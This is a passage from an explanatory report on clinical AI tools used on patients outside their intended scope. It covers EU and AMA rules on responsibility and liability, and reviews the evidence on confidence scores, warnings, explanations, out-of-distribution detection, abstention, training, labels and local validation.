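- Article 13 requires the provider, usually the maker, to supply instructions that let users interpret the output and use the system properly. These have to state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could create risks.
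- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output.
- Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system. According to Cognizant, a hospital must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

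These articles would have helped in the case of the six-year-old by requiring the maker to state that the software was for adults, and the hospital to follow that instruction instead of running the software on every chest X-ray.

Hospitals will have to wait for that protection. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, a category in which the original Act placed most medical devices. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation and national negligence law still apply.

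### Why language models fit these rules badly

All these rules assume that someone can state what a tool is for. Onitiu and colleagues argue that this is hard for a large language model, even one adapted to medicine. European device law asks a maker to define the intended use, then estimate the risks of that use, reduce them and monitor what remains. They call this process "forward-walking" and think it fails at the first step, defining the intended use.

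They imagine a model that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. It is intended for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, not for emergency care. One doctor uploads an X-ray and asks for a report on possible cancer. Another uploads an X-ray with the patient's notes and asks the model to rule out a lung abscess. The model answers both, so the second doctor has extended its use from lung cancer to other lung disease by typing a different question. She may not realise that this is outside the model's intended use.

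How developers test these models adds to the problem. Google tested Med-PaLM on medical examination questions and had people rate its answers for qualities such as agreement with scientific consensus. Such tests don't specify a patient, setting or decision, so they can't support a precise statement of intended use.

Onitiu and colleagues would reverse the order, so that a maker first identifies the model's likely users, the different tasks they might give it and the new hazards each task brings, and then defines an intended use it can defend. This would probably produce a more accurate label, and it might lead the maker to block some questions. The model could still give different answers to differently worded questions about the same X-ray.

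The proposal helps less with a general-purpose chatbot. In Europe and the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended purpose. A company that claims no medical purpose can therefore stay outside the device rules while doctors ask its chatbot about their patients.

The argument from knowledge and control still applies to that company. It should expect clinical use, since surveys find that most healthcare professionals have tried ChatGPT. It could test the model on common clinical questions and publish the results. A hospital has less control over this use than over its X-ray software, because it can't see what a doctor types into her own phone. But it can offer an approved model for a few tasks it has tested, and tell staff which tasks those are.

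### The American Medical Association's division of responsibility

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief on how to divide responsibility for clinical AI (Muoio (2026), *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA presented it as a call for "clear accountability to protect patients". *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between a tool and the patient when they don't control much of the tool's development and deployment.

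In a survey that the World Health Organization's European office published in November 2025, only four countries reported having standards for who is liable when an AI system makes an error, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit if vendors and hospitals bore more of the liability, so its argument needs checking. It is still sound as far as it goes, because no doctor on a ward could have corrected how Epic defined the start of sepsis. But by the same reasoning, doctors remain responsible for what they do know and control, such as whether to rely on software designed for adults when treating a six-year-old.

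The AMA's November policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable, and not the physician, when a defective AI product harms a patient, NewsBreak reported. Liability would then depend on what counts as defective, so a maker that clearly states its product's limits protects itself as well as the patient. If the maker of the chest X-ray software had clearly restricted it to adults, its failure on a child would hardly be a defect, and responsibility would fall mainly on the hospital that ran it and the doctor who relied on it. If the maker had known that the software was unreliable in children and said nothing, the missing warning could itself be a defect under American product liability law.

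## Whether explanations, warnings and training help clinicians notice the limits

A maker can state that its chest X-ray software is for adults, and a doctor can still forget this when the software marks nothing on a six-year-old's X-ray. Some remedies are meant to help her at that moment, such as having the software show how confident it is, explain its output, warn her about a doubtful result or return no result. Training and labels are meant to prepare her before such a case arrives. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on wrong predictions for ordinary patients, so the results need some interpretation before they apply to patients outside a tool's scope.

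### Confidence scores

Many tools return a probability, and a doctor might expect it to move toward 50 percent when the patient is unlike those the tool learned from. A very small model shows why it may not. Suppose developers have patients whose value x on some blood test lies between 20 and 60. They fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a measurement into a probability p, and get

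log-odds of disease = ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4 + 0.1x.

| x | Log-odds | Probability of disease | Patients with similar values in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 | 12% | Yes |
| 40 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 60 | 2 | 88% | Yes |
| 100 | 6 | 99.8% | None |

The model's prediction is least certain at 40, in the middle of its data, and most certain at 100, where it has no data. The probability depends on how far x is from 40, not on how many patients had similar values. The true risk might level off above 60, or a value of 100 might mean someone mishandled the sample. A doctor who checks only the results near 50 percent would check the patient at 40 and accept the result for the patient at 100.

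A margin of error doesn't solve the problem, because it can be narrower where there are no data. Suppose the data stop at 60 and fix the 50 percent point at 40, but leave the slope uncertain, between 0.06 and 0.14. The probability is then between 77 and 94 percent at 60, and between 97 and 99.98 percent at 100. The margin narrows because the calculation assumes that the straight line continues beyond 60.

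Image software can behave similarly. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes how photographs of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, can end up among an eye clinic's retinal images. A retinal tool that doesn't check its inputs may still return a probability for these images.

### A warning based on other models

A second opinion on the output might be more useful than the tool's own score. Qazi and colleagues had earlier shown that flawed chatbot advice misled physicians trained in AI. In June 2026 they posted a preprint on a warning based on such a second opinion, which they call a nudge, a change in how information appears that leaves people free to choose.

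Seventy-two physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and, below that, a numerical rating and a traffic light for the particular recommendation.

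According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues set the colour by having three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent. With a stated accuracy of 80 percent, for example, ratings of 90, 70 and 65 would average 75 and turn the light red.

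Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If that score covers all six cases and the warnings helped only in the three with errors, the gain in those three was about 15 points. Under the same assumption, the loss from flawed advice in the earlier trial was about 28 points, though the two trials used different cases and chatbots.

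This is good evidence for a cheap remedy, but the effect could be quite small, and the physicians were all registered in one country and judged written cases. The group that did better saw both the stated accuracy and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects. The result is also an average over sound and flawed advice, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also led physicians to reject some good recommendations.

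The result may not hold for out-of-scope cases. A model can detect a planted error when it can produce the right answer itself. If a patient is unlike anything in the models' training data, all three may give the same wrong answer with high confidence, and the light will be the same orange that appears beside many correct answers. The stated accuracy would also be misleading, because it comes from standard cases.

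### Explanations of the output

Studies of explanations have had mixed results. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, explanations or confidence scores made the output easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22 experiments, some of them among the same studies, the format mattered, and some formats tired users or led them to rely on the tool too much.

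Clinicians most need an explanation when a tool fails on a recognisable kind of patient. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied this situation by building models that were systematically wrong. They surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. According to MDedge, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

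Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with AI predictions and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

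Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that three of the six AI cases used a biased model. One such model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had based its prediction on, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

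| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 64.0% | −9.0 points |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to Healthcare Dive. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7 percent of the clinicians didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. They therefore had little reason to look for a pattern, which would have been hard to find in only three cases.

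Like an adult tool used on children, the biased model goes wrong for patients whom a doctor can easily identify. The trial is therefore the best available test of whether a heatmap would help with an out-of-scope patient, and the heatmaps helped very little. This is unsurprising because the bias was tied to age, and a heatmap can highlight part of a lung but can't show that the model would have scored a 50-year-old differently.

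Later experiments have varied this design. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with written explanations. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to assess 20 cases, each with a scan, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, by then an old model.

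| Output | How often the model was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

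The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column offers little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Some of the 12-point gain presumably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also made it slightly more accurate. The reasoning still helped after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's answer was correct. It had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, but that test excludes the cases where the format changed whether the model was right.

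The list of five diagnoses imitates what doctors are taught to do, but radiologists followed its first suggestion most of the time, even when that suggestion was wrong. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a similar result by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although many of the explanations contained errors.

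An explanation may work better if the doctor can check it against the image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* tested this with chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lungs. The AI's recommendation was right for 18 images and wrong for 6. Each image came with the same recommendation every time, so the images with wrong advice may simply have been harder to read. If the software marks nothing, as with the six-year-old, the doctor has no explanation to check.

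### Forming an opinion first

A doctor who sees the tool's answer first may look only for signs that support it. Hospitals could have her record her own opinion before the answer appears, but in the randomised trial mentioned earlier, by Everett and colleagues (2026), the order made little difference to accuracy. Bokov and colleagues report that clinicians in both groups made better diagnoses than those with conventional resources, but that clinicians working with the model did not automatically do better than the model alone.

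The order in which clinicians see the model's answer and form their own judgment may matter when the model is wrong, even if overall accuracy is similar either way. Suppose the model is right in 90 percent of cases, and seeing its answer first lowers clinicians' accuracy by 20 points in the other 10 percent. Their overall accuracy would fall by only 2 points, which a trial of ordinary size would probably not detect. To measure the effect on unusual patients, researchers would need to include many of them and report their results separately.

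Clinicians may still benefit from reading an image before they see the software's result. If the emergency doctor had read the six-year-old's X-ray first, she might have found the pneumonia herself. The disagreement would then have given her a reason to ask why the software had missed it. Finding the pneumonia would have protected the child even if she had never thought about the age limit.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

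Software can also check whether a new case resembles its training data, and withhold its answer if the case is too different. Engineers call the check out-of-distribution detection and the withholding abstention. One simple method measures distance:

1. Run the training cases through the tool and record the numbers it computes from each one. In a neural network, these are the internal values from which it calculates its answer.
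2. Find the mean m and the standard deviation s of each number.
3. For a new case with values f, calculate D = √(Σ((f − m)/s)²), where the sum covers all the numbers.
4. Choose a cut-off using familiar cases that played no part in the first two steps, for example the distance that 95 percent of them fall below.
5. If D is above the cut-off, show a message in place of the answer.

The logistic example uses only one number, x. If its mean is 40 and its standard deviation is 12, the patient at 60 has a distance of 1.7 and the patient at 100 has a distance of 5. With a cut-off of 2, the tool would show the first prediction and withhold the second, although the model is more confident about the second.

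Means and standard deviations leave out much of what the training data contain, and a tool's maker usually can't send a hospital the patient images used to train it for a fuller comparison. In *DIsoN*, Noble and Kamnitsas (2025) propose a way for the hospital to compare a new case with the training data while it and the maker exchange only a model's parameters, not images. They tested the method on 12 tasks with skin images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and tissue slides.

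A detector can err by letting an unfamiliar case through or by withholding the answer for a familiar one. Moving the cut-off makes one error less common and the other more common. Researchers often set it so that 95 percent of familiar cases pass, then report what share of unfamiliar cases also pass. The table gives results for the best version of a method in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. The last column applies the results to an imaginary clinic with 1,000 images, 50 of them unfamiliar.

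| Image set | AUROC | Unfamiliar images let through | Unfamiliar images caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases (Skin40) | 0.73 | 74% | 13 |
| Bowel tissue slides (NCT-CRC) | 0.91 | 38% | 31 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC-4) | 0.86 | 56% | 22 |

In each row, the clinic would also lose the answers for about 48 familiar images. Even with the bowel slides, most withheld answers would be for ordinary patients, so staff might soon treat the message as a nuisance.

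Other results look far better because the test was easier. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports a detector that correctly sorted 99 of 100 images, of which 50 were brain MRI images and 50 were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. The one error was apparently a rejected MRI image. The paper acknowledges that its test left out harder cases, such as CT scans of the brain and MRI images with artefacts.

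Radiologists need help noticing images that look ordinary but differ in a way that affects the tool, such as those from a scanner with new software. The skin and tissue results suggest that detectors are much weaker on subtle differences than on obvious ones, such as a holiday photograph among brain scans, which a radiologist would notice without help.

Detectors that compare patients' data with the training data can't reveal that someone is using a prediction for the wrong purpose. When a hospital treated predicted cost as a measure of need, its patients' data were just like the data the algorithm had learned from. The hospital was using the prediction to answer a different question, and that question isn't among the inputs a detector checks.

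A language model at least receives the question as part of its input, but it may still answer when it shouldn't. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites work by Machcha and colleagues showing that a model can be good at diagnosis without being good at abstaining. The paper also separates two responses that most tests combine: asking for more information and passing the case to a clinician. This distinction matters for scope because another blood result may settle a doubtful diagnosis, but more information about a premature baby won't show whether the model was tested on premature babies.

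### What clinicians do when the tool abstains

Developers usually assume that when a tool gives no answer, a doctor will decide as she would have without it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The patients again had respiratory failure, and the clinicians made treatment decisions for the same three conditions. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model was wrong about at least one condition.

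The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction, and had to tick a box confirming that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
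|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its original level, but clinicians omitted needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. When a patient needed a treatment, they omitted it in 42 of every 100 cases, compared with 31 when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent. Conditions whose predictions stayed on the screen may also have come to mind more easily. The researchers warn that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

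Omitted treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Clinicians might learn from experience to interpret an abstention correctly, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the trial was too small for a formal comparison.

The trial probably chose what to withhold more accurately than a real system could, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses. They hid every wrong prediction and added a few correct ones, about 11 percent of the total, to imitate an imperfect system. A real detector would miss many wrong predictions. However, a detector that recognised a child's X-ray would normally withhold the whole result, whereas clinicians in this trial often saw predictions for some conditions and not for others. The researchers mention an earlier experiment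 on wildlife conservation in which people saw either all the predictions or none, and abstention did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Withholding the whole result may therefore be safer than withholding part of it, but nobody has shown this for clinicians.

### Training

Two thirds of the clinicians in the 2023 trial didn't know about demographic bias, so teaching them might help, but general teaching about AI may not be enough. Planted errors still misled the trained physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and some of the students Hayden and colleagues tested did worse with a chatbot even after a lecture on what AI can and can't do. Neither study had an untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

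To explain what kind of teaching would work, Hanhart and Zohar cite a review by Norman and colleagues, which found that general lessons on cognitive biases, critical thinking or reflection don't consistently make diagnoses more accurate. One related exercise, deliberate reflection, does help. A doctor lists which features of a case support her leading diagnosis and which count against it. Hanhart and Zohar think this works because it makes her use specific knowledge about the case.

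If they are right, a course should teach the limits of the particular tools that a hospital uses. Doctors could practise by listing how a patient resembles and differs from the patients the tool was tested on. In a national survey that Hanhart and Zohar cite, fewer than one in six ophthalmologists and residents felt prepared for AI, and more than three quarters wanted structured education on it. But the case for teaching each tool's limits rests on research into ordinary diagnosis, and none of these studies compared doctors who had learned a tool's limits with doctors who hadn't.

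### Labels and local validation

A model card is a short document that states what a model is for, which data its developers used and how well it performed, ideally for each group of patients. It puts a tool's scope in one place, but it can help only if clinicians read it and remember it when they see a patient outside that scope.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested something similar to part of a label. Its 121 participants judged whether patients had a bacterial throat infection. Along with the AI's advice, 39 saw figures on the tool's performance, 39 saw which features had contributed to the prediction and 43 saw similar examples. Average sensitivity was between 60 and 62 percent in all three groups, compared with 10 percent when participants used an existing clinical rule. Performance figures did about as well as explanations,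 and they are much easier for a maker to supply. But the figures described the tool's general performance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a line such as "not tested on children" would make a doctor treat a child's result differently.

In local validation, a hospital tests a tool on its own patients before clinicians see the output, so this safeguard doesn't depend on anyone noticing an unusual patient during a shift. If the tool does badly on children, the hospital can switch it off for them, and if it does well, they come within its validated scope. *An Exploratory Study*, a small pilot of language models reading urological images, is typical in recommending validation in the intended population, with planned tests of subgroups.

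The Michigan sepsis study and the Freiburg X-ray study show that hospital data can reveal both kinds of result, but they measured how the tools performed, not what clinicians did with the findings. The continued use of Epic's first model suggests that bad results don't always change practice. Strong and colleagues found that research on clinicians working with AI often discusses accountability and patient safety but rarely tests them, so hospitals have little evidence about how best to turn a validation result into safer care.

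### Ranking the remedies for out-of-scope cases

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports using them for patients outside a tool's scope. A ranking for errors on ordinary patients would be different, with the traffic-light warning near the top.

| Rank | Remedy | Closest test to an out-of-scope case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local validation | Tools run on a hospital's own patients, including children | Revealed both failure and good performance; effect on clinicians unmeasured |
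| 2 | Detection and abstention | Detectors tested on unfamiliar images; clinicians tested with a near-perfect detector | Good on gross mismatches and weak on subtle ones; fewer unneeded treatments, but more omitted ones than without AI |
| 3 | Warning based on other models | Randomised trial with planted errors | Better diagnostic reasoning; untested on unfamiliar patients |
| 4 | Own opinion first | Randomised trial of both orders | Similar accuracy in both |
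| 5 | Labels | Experiment with general performance figures | About as good as explanations |
| 6 | Training | Studies in which everyone had training | Some participants still misled |
| 7 | Explanations | Randomised trial with a model biased against certain patients | Heatmaps didn't restore accuracy |
| 8 | The tool's own confidence score | Logistic example | Can be highest where there are no data |

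Researchers have studied explanations more thoroughly than training, but explanations rank lower because the most relevant trial found that they didn't work. Tool-specific training and labels might each turn out to be useful or useless, so the order of ranks 4 to 6 is close to a guess.

Ranking abstention second and the traffic-light warning third is also debatable. The warning improved physicians' reasoning overall, while abstention led clinicians to leave out more treatments. Abstention ranks higher because researchers have at least tested detectors on unfamiliar images. A trial that showed clinicians the warning for patients outside a tool's scope could reverse that order, especially if the three models' answers about those patients proved uncertain.
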